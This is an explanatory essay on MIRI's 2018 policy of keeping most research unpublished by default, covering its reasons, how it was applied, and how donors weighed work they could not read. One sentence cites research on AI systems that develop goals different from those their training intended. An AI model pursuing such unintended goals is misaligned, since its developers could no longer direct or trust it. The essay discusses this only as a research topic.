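# MIRI's 2018 Policy of Keeping Its Research Unpublished by Default

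## What did MIRI decide in 2018, and what did the decision cover?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Nate Soares (2018), its executive director at the time, explained the change in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a long post that also described MIRI's strategy and encouraged software engineers to apply for jobs. He called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI depended on donations, so its donors would now mostly be funding research they could not read.

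MIRI studies alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. In 2018 it was mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking and that nobody had yet built. Soares thought AGI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it using techniques that produced systems they could not interpret.

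### Deconfusion, and the example of logical induction

MIRI's staff believed that researchers still lacked the concepts needed even to state the alignment problem properly. They called developing these concepts "deconfusion". Soares defined it informally as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples was infinity. A ten-year-old might wonder what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians in 1700 were about as confused. Students today can learn how to reason about infinity coherently because later mathematicians worked it out.

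The clearest example from MIRI's own research is logical induction, which MIRI (2016) introduced as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims faster than anyone can prove them. A long enough calculation would show whether some very distant digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not done the calculation would sensibly put the chance at one in ten, but standard probability theory does not allow that answer. It requires anyone certain of a set of axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof, so the probability would have to be 0 or 1 from the start.

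The logical induction algorithm works somewhat like a betting market. It sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement and revises the prices as a slow theorem-prover produces proofs. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement proves true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A trader who noticed that about one digit in ten is a 7 could keep making money if the prices of statements that a particular digit is a 7 stayed far from 0.1. Those prices therefore have to move close to 0.1, and they do so long before the proofs arrive.

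The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, but this did not trouble Soares. He was excited that MIRI's researchers could now write down a theory of how, in principle, to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody there could do a few years earlier. This mattered more to him than the algorithm or any theorem about it. MIRI measured its progress by whether it had become less confused in this way, and papers were a by-product, which helps explain why it could consider giving up publication.

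### Two lines of work

Logical induction came out of agent foundations, the older and more mathematical of MIRI's two research programmes, which goes back to an agenda of 2014. It deals with reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Most textbook models put the decision-maker outside its environment, as a player sits outside a chessboard, and a real machine has no such position. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) divided the programme into four problems:

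- how a system can model a world larger than itself;
- how it should weigh the consequences of choices it will not make;
- how people can hand a task to a very capable system and trust it to carry the task out;
- how to keep a system's own components from working at cross purposes.

MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski explained all four to a wider audience in *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated posts that appeared shortly before the new policy.

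MIRI never gave the second programme a proper name and called it its "new research directions". MIRI (2017) said in its December fundraiser that it wanted to try out some ideas in running code. It had hired its first engineers to do this, including Jesse Liptrap, from Google, and Nick Tarleton, former lead architect at the search startup Quixey. It hoped to add about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers.

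A year later Soares outlined this work. The ideas came from him, from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and from the researcher Benya Fallenstein, who had started on a predecessor about three years before. The most ambitious part was a search for new foundations for optimization. Modern machine learning rests on gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's numerical settings in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors. The finished network can perform well even if nobody understands it, which is usually the case. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly but whose workings people could understand from the beginning. It did not expect the method to compete on speed or convenience, and Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

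He named two further themes. One was to find parts of thinking that could be transparent as thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. The other was to build software versions of alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had put on a computer. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose strict type system lets the computer check that a program's pieces fit together before it runs.

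MIRI mainly withheld its work on these new directions. Soares said MIRI would not distribute their technical details "anytime soon", but he said no such thing about agent foundations, much of which was already in print. The subject matter helps explain the difference. A general-purpose alternative to gradient descent, if MIRI ever found one, might interest everyone building AI products, including those who cared nothing for safety, whereas few of them have any use for a theorem about the probability of unproved statements.

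### The rule

Soares wrote that from then on, "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless there was "an explicit decision to release those results". He expected such a decision to be "based usually on a specific anticipated safety upside from their release".

The last phrase required somebody to point to a particular good that releasing a result would do for safety. It would not ordinarily be enough for the result to be harmless, interesting, or wanted by colleagues at other institutions. The words "most" and "usually" left MIRI some freedom, and Soares did not specify who would make the decision or how soon anyone would reconsider a result.

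Computer scientists usually publish by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* pointed out that AI researchers routinely put their papers on a free public repository before any peer review. They need a reason to withhold a paper, whereas researchers under MIRI's policy need a reason to publish one. The difference matters most for results where nobody can identify a clear danger or benefit, which would usually be published but which MIRI's policy keeps private.

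Soares wanted to keep open the option of releasing a finding to the general public, only to other closed safety groups, or to groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. He accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI to do any good, and he acknowledged that the delays might be very long.

Some results stayed unpublished because MIRI had also decided, alongside the policy, to spend less effort on exposition. Soares mentioned that he had come across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how a system can justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. MIRI had posed that problem publicly as part of agent foundations, and he meant to publish the answer. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he was no longer putting much time into papers. A gap in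 MIRI's publications after 2018 is therefore not in itself evidence that it was keeping results secret.

### How MIRI applied it

Some staff kept publishing. In its report on the following year, MIRI (2019) listed *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, which is about AI systems that develop goals different from the ones their training was meant to instil. It also listed an argument by Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar for alignment approaches that don't use models of humans, and pointed to Demski's many posts on decision-making and learning.

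The list is a poor guide to MIRI's work as a whole. MIRI told donors that most of its work was not "public-facing" and that the items it described might not be representative. The research team was about to reach 20 people, and the published work came from a handful of them. Hubinger, the first author of the most prominent paper, joined the staff only after it had appeared. Buck Shlegeris was more typical of the engineering side. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, he said that his technical work was mostly on nondisclosed research and involved mathematics and programming.

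When Hubinger joined MIRI in late 2019, he announced in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his research would remain public by default. He thought it important to collaborate with the rest of the field, and he and MIRI had agreed that his agenda was "a reasonable exception" to the policy. He would still check his results for possible harm, and would try to publish anything that did not seem to him to pose a meaningful risk.

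In a comment under Hubinger's post, Soares suggested that the exception was less of a departure from the policy than it looked. He wrote that if everyone working on a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, then it should be, without any "bureaucracy". He added that the policy was meant to remove the pressure to decide about publication too early, and that he did not want it to override what researchers had concluded after proper thought. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019), which directs readers to both the post and the comment, confirms that Soares wrote the comment.

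This is milder than the 2018 wording. The original rule required an expected safety benefit, usually for a particular result. Under the test in the comment, a whole programme could be public if its researchers agreed that it obviously should be. But Soares thought machine learning rewards publication so heavily that many people would jump to calling their work obviously safe when the evidence did not support it. He also predicted that researchers with any unease about their work would benefit from a closed default. Even so, the comment leaves much of the decision to the researchers, which fits what Garrabrant, Demski and Hubinger were visibly doing. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if the strict rule governed the new research directions, where doubts were common, and the looser test governed the rest.

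### Earlier secrecy

MIRI had held research back before. Larks, who wrote a yearly review of AI safety organisations for donors under a pseudonym, knew of at least one result that MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010, for similar reasons. As far as Larks knew in 2018, the result was still unpublished, and MIRI might have forgotten it.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in a passage quoted by Soares that MIRI also "tried paranoidly to make sure" logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the theory contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice, which she considered an even more extreme example. MIRI published both. The worry that abstract theory might help somebody build dangerous AI was thus well established by 2018,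 but until then MIRI had dealt with it case by case.

Secrecy seems to have become more systematic in 2017. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the organisation became "very secretive about research" as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. She recalled that many of her colleagues had secret projects, and that she and others were told not to ask one another what they were working on, since a truthful reply might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. This is one person's recollection, in a post that is sharply critical of MIRI, but a public document supports the point that private research came before the announcement. When MIRI rated its own progress in March 2018, it left out research that it did not expect to make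 public in the near future.

The November announcement therefore mainly increased how much MIRI would keep private, since it already kept some research secret. About a year earlier, Larks had understood that the secret research would largely be in addition to the existing programmes. That was a fair reading of what MIRI told donors in December 2017, when it promised to explore new directions while continuing with agent foundations, and spoke of sharing new insights with leading AI developers. Larks now took the policy to mean that all of MIRI's programmes would become essentially secret. The 2019 publications show that this was an overstatement, though Soares's phrase "most results" encouraged that reading.

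### First reactions

Readers of *On MIRI's new research directions* on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, were mostly sympathetic. One thought that not publishing by default was very bad for building a research field but sensible for a group that had set field-building aside. Another, planning a dissertation on AI systems with deliberately limited ambition, understood the decision but did not look forward to duplicating insights MIRI already had.

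Axios described the decision as a break with the openness of computer science and the most extreme response it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work. It noted that OpenAI, then another prominent AI research nonprofit, also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, according to its charter. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that OpenAI was still at an early stage with this and that MIRI's questions were worth debating. He thought it useful that somebody had taken the step, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences.

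## Why did MIRI want its research private, and do the reasons hold?

Soares was trying to convey how he thought about the decision, and did not claim that his argument would persuade every rational person. His reasons vary in strength, and some would justify much less secrecy than MIRI adopted. They all reflected a sense of urgency, because MIRI wanted to finish its conceptual work before anyone built AGI. Soares thought much of that work had to happen in sequence, since some confusions cannot be resolved until others have been. He therefore cared mostly about how fast MIRI's own researchers could work. He thought MIRI could leave outreach to others, since plenty of people worried about AGI were already doing it.

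### Insights that might help build AI

The most important reason was that safety research could help others build more powerful AI, a side effect called a capability externality. Soares explained this worry with two analogies.

One example was interval arithmetic. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, and the small errors can add up over a long calculation. A program that uses interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. If a quantity lies between 1.99 and 2.01, the program gives its square root as between about 1.410 and 1.418, and the true answer is certain to fall in that range. Inventing this method takes careful thought about how errors arise, but the method makes no calculation faster, so its discoverer would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends. Soares thought that if MIRI's insights turned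 out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

The other was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their algorithms, although it can't sort cat pictures by itself and an engineer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about probability. When researchers train an image classifier, for example, they usually penalise it more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the correct label. The mathematicians who first studied games of chance could not have foreseen this use. If a theory of alignable AI were like probability theory, it might help people who wanted to build powerful AI and had no interest in alignment.

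Soares did not know which analogy would fit. He thought it was very hard to predict what other ideas an insight might make possible five or ten years later, so he concluded that MIRI should be slow to release anything.

Soares conceded that this argument weakens if AGI is near. If deep learning, the neural-network approach behind most recent progress, were already close to producing AGI, a new theory would have little time to affect how people built it. MIRI's work would then matter mainly where it applied directly to deep-learning systems. Many of his colleagues thought short timelines at least plausible, but they disagreed with one another, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. This is a sensible hedge. But secrecy also achieves less if AGI is very far away, because other people then have decades to find the same ideas. It helps most if AGI is far enough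 away for a deep idea to change how people build AI, but too near for somebody else to discover the idea first. He gave no estimate of how likely that was.

Another difficulty is that almost any basic research might have uses nobody foresees. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) later collected researchers' views on the same dilemma in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside trained neural networks. One reader commented that withholding physics because someone might somehow use it for a bomb would achieve almost nothing, unless there was a specific reason for suspicion, as there was with fission. Another replied that the scientists who studied fission had not been working on weapons either. Soares did have a specific reason for singling out alignment, because it is so close to capabilities research. How much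 weight this reason deserves depends on how often safety work has made AI more capable.

The evidence that safety research improves AI capabilities is mixed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique that also improves performance. But it is a practical training method and only weak evidence about abstract theory. Interpretability is a closer comparison, and Hobbhahn and Chan thought it had been responsible for very few capability gains. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which concerns a language-model design called H3, knew of other inventors who credited interpretability research, but knew of no case that had contributed to the best models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*,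 however, says that sustained study of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements".

Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability tools will help capabilities more as they become more useful for alignment. If so, any lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools are still poor. The danger Soares described is therefore a real possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

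Soares later drew a milder conclusion from the same worry. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that interpretability researchers were not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closing the field would stunt its growth. He expected them to need privacy later, if they succeeded. MIRI, by contrast, closed its new research near the beginning, in 2018. He could defend the difference, since he thought many people could make incremental progress on interpretability, while MIRI had stopped trying to build a field. But his later view implies that the fear of helping capabilities does not by itself require early secrecy.

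### Who gains from publication

Much of the debate about dangerous AI research borrowed its ideas from computer security. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), published three months before MIRI's announcement, described "responsible disclosure", in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its makers and gives them time to fix it before going public. Several experts recommended this as a model for other fields. It fits MIRI's case badly because nobody can patch a general idea about optimization.

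Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when the security model applies. This depends partly on whether people who might do harm would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. For defenders, it matters whether a remedy exists, how many more people will look for one, and how easily it can spread. Software flaws fit the model well because programmers can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Many misuses of AI fit it poorly. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security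 in a significant fraction of cases.

This analysis gives MIRI only limited support. It covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science, including the ability to see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account. An appendix extends the analysis to accidents, which are closer to what MIRI feared. In that case the "attackers" are developers who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of safety, and the main defence is to repair the technology itself. Alignment research is supposed to supply that repair, so if MIRI withholds a result from a careless developer, it might also withhold what would have made the developer's system safe.

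The Goldilocks zone, meaning the people who could exploit an idea but would not have found it themselves, helps MIRI's case more. If MIRI's ideas were as original as its staff hoped, people at the best AI laboratories would be in that position with a new theory of optimization, so secrecy matters more the better the research is.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advised researchers to choose the decision they would want the whole field to make. MIRI's policy is hard to reconcile with this advice, because MIRI benefited from other groups' publishing. Soares thought 2018 was an unusually good time for alignment theory partly because MIRI was in contact with a lively practical field, and it could stay in contact because other groups kept publishing. When Hobbhahn and Chan asked him about interpretability five years later, he said that if it were all up to him, he would create a large community that shared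 its work freely among its members, kept it from outsiders and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. MIRI's policy allowed sharing with other closed groups, but Soares announced no such community in 2018.

### Freedom to explore

Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. He reported that many of them flinched away from ideas when they hadn't worked out the implications for capabilities, usually because doing so took a lot of effort. Under the new policy, they could discuss a half-formed idea with colleagues at once and consider its dangers when somebody proposed releasing it outside MIRI, instead of beforehand. Soares believed that people who look only for ideas they can share with everybody rule out everything that is "only probably safe", which might include most of the deep insights MIRI needed.

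Soares's evidence came from closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone knew that nobody would share the ideas outside, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. He and other researchers said they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged further.

These are self-reports without a comparison group. A retreat also takes people away from email and meetings, and people who expect secrecy to help may be more likely to report that it does. To isolate the effect of secrecy, MIRI would have had to hold similar retreats where people were free to publish, and have someone judge the ideas without knowing which kind of retreat they came from. The effect is still plausible. In the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions*, David Manheim recognised it from biosecurity, where researchers avoid publicly discussing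 how to prevent certain threats in case they give someone the idea. He thought that having to keep what you think about separate from what you discuss "imposes a real cost".

But this reason supports private discussion more clearly than it supports indefinite secrecy, since an organisation could let its staff talk freely and then publish whatever passed a review. Soares could best reply that the benefit depends on a firm promise of privacy, and that people who expected most of their ideas to be published within months would start censoring themselves again. That may be true, but the retreats tested only a firm promise, so they don't show whether a weaker one would also work.

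*I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), an essay that cites MIRI's policy as an example of excessive caution, describes a similar problem. Its author thought the fear of speeding up AI was paralysing alignment researchers. Working out how to build an aligned general intelligence requires learning something about building a general intelligence, so researchers who avoid all such knowledge will avoid the work most likely to succeed. The essay recommended that researchers stop worrying about timelines and concentrate on reducing risk. MIRI's policy instead let its researchers postpone the worry. They could pursue a risky idea, so part of the criticism does not apply to them, but the people building the most advanced systems would still not see the results.

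### Focus, and the loss of outside checking

Soares also thought privacy helped researchers concentrate, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He observed that early scientific work had often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they could slowly develop a new way of seeing a problem without constantly translating it into other people's language. Many startup founders had also described the advantages of "stealth mode", in which a company keeps its product secret. MIRI encouraged its researchers to stop worrying about whether their ideas were persuasive or easy to defend. A LessWrong reader gave the example of Alexander Grothendieck, who believed that three years of isolated work in the 1940s had given him the confidence to do mathematics without relying on consensus.

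These examples are selective, because people remember the isolated scientists who were right. But a startup leaves stealth mode when it has something to sell, and then learns whether customers want it. MIRI's researchers did have some checks. Soares told applicants that they would get clear feedback from whether their code passed the type-checker and whether they had a proof. Such tests catch errors in an argument, but they do not show whether it addresses the right problem.

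In a 2019 online discussion, one participant criticised the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation with close ties to MIRI, arguing that having to explain your work to others is one of the main ways you find out for yourself whether it is true. The same person thought MIRI had a healthy habit of withdrawing to concentrate and then coming back to explain, and suggested that a research group should go no more than about five years without explaining its work. The argument still has some force for deconfusion, since people can feel much less confused and be mistaken.

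A case from interpretability shows what outsiders can contribute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third study that found both were partly right. If either team had kept its work private, nobody would have noticed the conflict.

Publication does not guarantee this kind of attention, though. A small pilot study in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so few of them the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent, but such checking is evidently not routine. Soares had found that even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood them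 deeply. MIRI was therefore giving up only the chance of a good critic, though that chance is still worth something to a small group with unusual views.

### Faraday and Maxwell

Soares also argued that outsiders would lose little. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and he did not expect them to. He compared MIRI's work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and Soares thought they could likewise wait for MIRI's ideas.

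The history fits the policy poorly, because Maxwell depended on Faraday's published work. *Maxwell on Faraday* (2009) quotes Maxwell as saying that he resolved to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read through Faraday's *Experimental Researches in Electricity*. The encyclopedia entry *Maxwell, James Clerk* dates the *Researches* to 1839 and Maxwell's first publications on the subject to the 1850s, so Faraday's ideas were in print for over a decade before Maxwell, who had different skills, turned them into mathematics. Under a rule like MIRI's, Maxwell would probably have had to join Faraday's laboratory to read them. A LessWrong reader similarly argued that students who might join MIRI in five years prepare by reading its work, and that the dedicated ones would read even rough scraps.

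Soares's claims that the research was useless to others and too dangerous to publish are compatible if they concern different times. An idea that nobody can use in 2018 may be usable in 2028, and MIRI could not take it back once it was published. But if capabilities researchers might find a use for it by then, so might alignment researchers, so Soares needs some reason to expect more harm than benefit. The most likely reason is that far more people were trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe. He counted only three other dedicated technical alignment teams, and he said that withholding research would feel like a much greater loss if the rest of the world shared MIRI's confusions. This view was reasonable in 2018, but it becomes weaker as more people take up alignment.

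Whether the reasons hold also depends on what kind of progress MIRI expected. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* pointed out that secrecy seems to do little harm if you expect one big insight, but a lot if you expect a tool that improves because thousands of people use it and complain about it. MIRI's theoretical work was closer to the search for an insight, but a practical alternative to gradient descent would have been a tool.

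### Keeping options open

Because publication can't be undone, keeping a result private lets MIRI leave the decision for later. Soares expected MIRI to be better able in the future to decide what to release and to whom. He acknowledged that waiting gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

Sometimes a researcher loses little by waiting to publish. In a reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, one researcher said there are ideas that, if true, people are bound to discover on the way to AGI. He keeps these to himself until someone else publishes them, and can then discuss them freely. He decides case by case, which he finds stressful but far better than a blanket policy. Hobbhahn and Chan also preferred not to treat all work alike. They would show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first and publish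 the rest widely. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

More recent proposals require whoever wants to withhold research to justify doing so. Navaie proposes that a committee, normally including an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, approve each restriction. Its members would have to state who could misuse the material and in what way, how much harm was likely, whether redaction or limited access would be enough, and when they would reconsider. A public log would record each decision to withhold material and who signed it, without revealing the contents, and outsiders could appeal.

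MIRI's rule did the opposite, and Soares's main argument would be hard to put on Navaie's form, because Soares thought nobody could predict how others would use a deep insight. But a log and a review date would have revealed few secrets and made MIRI more likely to use the options it was preserving. Navaie would not have demanded polished papers either, since for exploratory work he asks researchers only to label their conjectures, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.

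*Position* (2026) discusses a different danger, that censors could deliberately misuse alignment methods that work as intended. The paper takes this danger seriously but opposes halting alignment research, because badly aligned systems already harm people.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would struggle more to attract and evaluate new researchers, with fewer chances to try out collaborations.
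- It would do less to speed up researchers elsewhere by sharing insights as they arose.
- It would receive fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- It would find it harder to raise money, because donors would see less of its work.
- It would bear the social and logistical costs of keeping secrets.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try hard to make up some of the loss in recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere. He thought MIRI would probably have to accept the other three drawbacks in full: lost feedback, harder fundraising and the burden of secrecy itself. The drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, when it had less money and outreach seemed more clearly its strength.

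Soares still predicted a significant speed-up on balance. The loss of feedback is the most direct reason to doubt that prediction, because a mistake that an outsider would have caught could use up whatever time the researchers had saved. He did not estimate the size of either effect.

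## How could donors and reviewers judge research they could not read?

Soares had predicted that the policy would make fundraising harder. Larks gave the fullest explanation of why, in his yearly reviews for donors. He was sympathetic to MIRI. He had once been a summer fellow there, had friends on the staff and had donated to it for many years.

### Output against budget

Larks compared his role to that of a securities analyst. He read what each group had published during the year, judged how useful it was, and weighed that against the group's spending. He also divided each group's reserves by its planned budget to estimate how many years the money would last, and so how urgently it needed donations.

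He concentrated on papers, partly because they are easier to measure than outreach and partly because he thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers. He thought many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area preferred to find brilliant people and back them, and he worried that this favoured skilled talkers and the funders' own friends. He considered past results a better guide, and readers could check his account of them.

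This method fails when most of the output is unpublished. Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions such as *Embedded Agency*. That would suggest a bad year for most groups, but for MIRI it might only reflect the policy.

An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a donor loses. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a research group is productive. Productive groups publish something in 90 per cent of years, and unproductive groups in 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 such groups, 30 of the 300 productive ones and 560 of the 700 unproductive ones will publish nothing in a given year. Only 30 of those 590 groups are productive, so a year without publications lowers the donor's estimate from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

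Now suppose all these groups keep their results private by default. Productive groups are silent in 95 per cent of years and unproductive ones in 99 per cent, so 285 productive and 693 unproductive groups are silent in a given year. After a silent year, the donor's estimate of the chance that a group is productive is 285 out of 978, or about 29 per cent. Even four silent years in a row would lower it only to about 27 per cent.

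MIRI's silence was poor evidence that its research was failing. But donors had also lost their usual way of finding out whether it was, so their decision to give depended almost entirely on what they already thought of MIRI.

The example does not count the group's choice of secrecy as evidence. If unproductive groups were twice as likely as productive ones to choose secrecy, because they had less to show, that choice alone would lower the donor's estimate from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent.

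### Charlatans and infohazards

Larks accepted much of MIRI's case. He thought AI safety was full of infohazards, true information whose spread could cause harm, and that MIRI was in just the kind of situation that might require extreme secrecy. If somebody had to do secret research to save the world, he couldn't name anyone clearly better suited than MIRI. He also did not want a need for money to make researchers publish too early.

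But he saw a dilemma for funders. If they give money to people who say their work is very important and must be secret, charlatans will take advantage of them. If they refuse, they give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous results. MIRI's honesty would not remove this problem, because other groups would learn from how donors treated MIRI.

He could think of several explanations for MIRI's silence besides the one it gave. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. In 2019 he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But he wrote that history had many examples of talented, reclusive teams that spent years on "pointless stuff in splendid isolation".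 This is the most worrying of his alternatives, because it could happen without any dishonesty and the researchers themselves would be the least likely to notice it.

Larks considered two main remedies. The first was to have researchers of impeccable character, whose moral code donors understood and trusted. He did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met this standard. Good character also protects donors much better against fraud than against honest mistakes, so meeting the standard would not have ruled out the isolation he feared.

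His other remedy was for major donors to become insiders who would read the secret work and check that it deserved support. Smaller donors could then rely on their approval. This deals with mistakes as well as fraud, provided the insiders are competent and independent enough to say no. Larks had seen no sign of such an arrangement, though he joked that MIRI might be keeping it secret from him.

### Four years of decisions

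Larks ended each review by saying where he would give his own money. He wrote this part in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

In 2018 he praised MIRI's "highly non-replaceable and groundbreaking work", which had persuaded him to donate for many years, but wrote that he could not "in good faith" do so again "given their lack of disclosure". He also noted that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley that had impressed him with the quality and volume of its work, and to the smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He also planned to start paying individual researchers after they had done something useful. This would spare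 him from having to trust that unseen work was good, but it would not help researchers whose results might never be published.

In his 2019 decision, he repeated the sentence about good faith and again mentioned MIRI's budget. Because he gave both reasons, his refusal to donate does not show that secrecy alone was the cause.

That year he also worried about MIRI's isolation. Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, an account of rational choice by Yudkowsky and Soares. Larks thought their objections mostly failed, which he counted in MIRI's favour. But the philosophers had convinced him that MIRI's researchers did not properly understand the academic work they were criticising, and he suspected secrecy had made this isolation worse. MIRI asked him to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had just accepted one of its papers on decision theory.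 Secrecy can't have caused the original misunderstanding, since it appeared in published work. The philosophers could point it out only because they could read that work, and nobody outside MIRI could have done the same for its private research.

By 2020 Larks was slightly more favourable to MIRI. He wrote, in an encoded verdict, that it seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. But he could not support funding a large organisation "without tangible evidence for many years". He intended to make a significant donation to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

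In explaining his 2021 decision, Larks wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others "simply do not provide the level of disclosure required for evaluation". He did not name MIRI, but by then it fitted both descriptions, since it had strong reserves and most of its work was still private. He warned readers not to treat his choice as a recommendation, because he had many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose.

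That year he donated to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers and small projects. He thought the fund's public disclosure had been weak but that what it had told him privately was adequate, so he was willing to rely on confidential information when he could see it himself. MIRI had been generous with its time in explaining its position to him, but that had not given him enough evidence to judge its research.

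In December 2020, MIRI announced that it was disappointed with its new research directions. Larks wrote that this did not change his opinion much, since he had never given the secret programme much credit. Giving secret research little credit kept him from funding a disappointing project, but he would also have turned the project down if it had been successful.

### Pace and Kosoy reply

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied to the 2019 review that he thought secrecy had removed little outside checking, because there had been little before. He said most of academia and industry had taken no interest in MIRI's research. A few independent thinkers, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with it, but they mostly said they didn't see why it would work, and Pace doubted they would ever have proved that it couldn't.

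He had never relied on outside experts anyway. He endorsed donating to MIRI because he trusted how its leaders reasoned and thought their wider view of AI had been coherent and unusually successful. He also thought the policy fitted MIRI's past behaviour. MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a real result, so he saw no reason to suspect that it had turned to secrecy to hide a lack of results.

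This last point is a good answer to the suspicion that unproductive groups are more likely to choose secrecy. The claim about outside checking is weaker. Another commenter reminded Pace that a major funder had asked outsiders to evaluate MIRI's work and had made a substantial grant because of logical induction. Pace agreed, though he said the grant had not influenced his own opinion much. His confidence had also depended partly on publication. He had found most of MIRI's papers confusing, and first felt he understood what guided the technical research when he read *Embedded Agency*.

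Pace had reservations too, because he thought secrecy was bad for public discussion and recruitment. He wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results, such as the tiling agents solution. He also put more weight than Larks did on MIRI's admission that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. Larks discounted such statements because he thought they mostly reflected how much an organisation liked to promote itself. Pace replied that a somewhat negative report was hardly self-promotion. Without that admission, he would have feared learning years later that MIRI had long known the research was doomed.

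Pace's argument works for someone who already trusts MIRI, but it gives everyone else little reason to start trusting it. The argument would apply equally well to a misguided group with thoughtful leaders and loyal supporters.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whose work MIRI funded, thought it fair to evaluate an organisation only by what it published, a way to judge MIRI that did not depend on trust. But she took Larks to imply that a nondisclosure policy disqualified a group immediately, and she disagreed. She compared private research to management overhead. Donors would rather spend nothing on overhead, she argued, but they should still prefer a charity with high overhead and excellent results to one with low overhead that achieves little.

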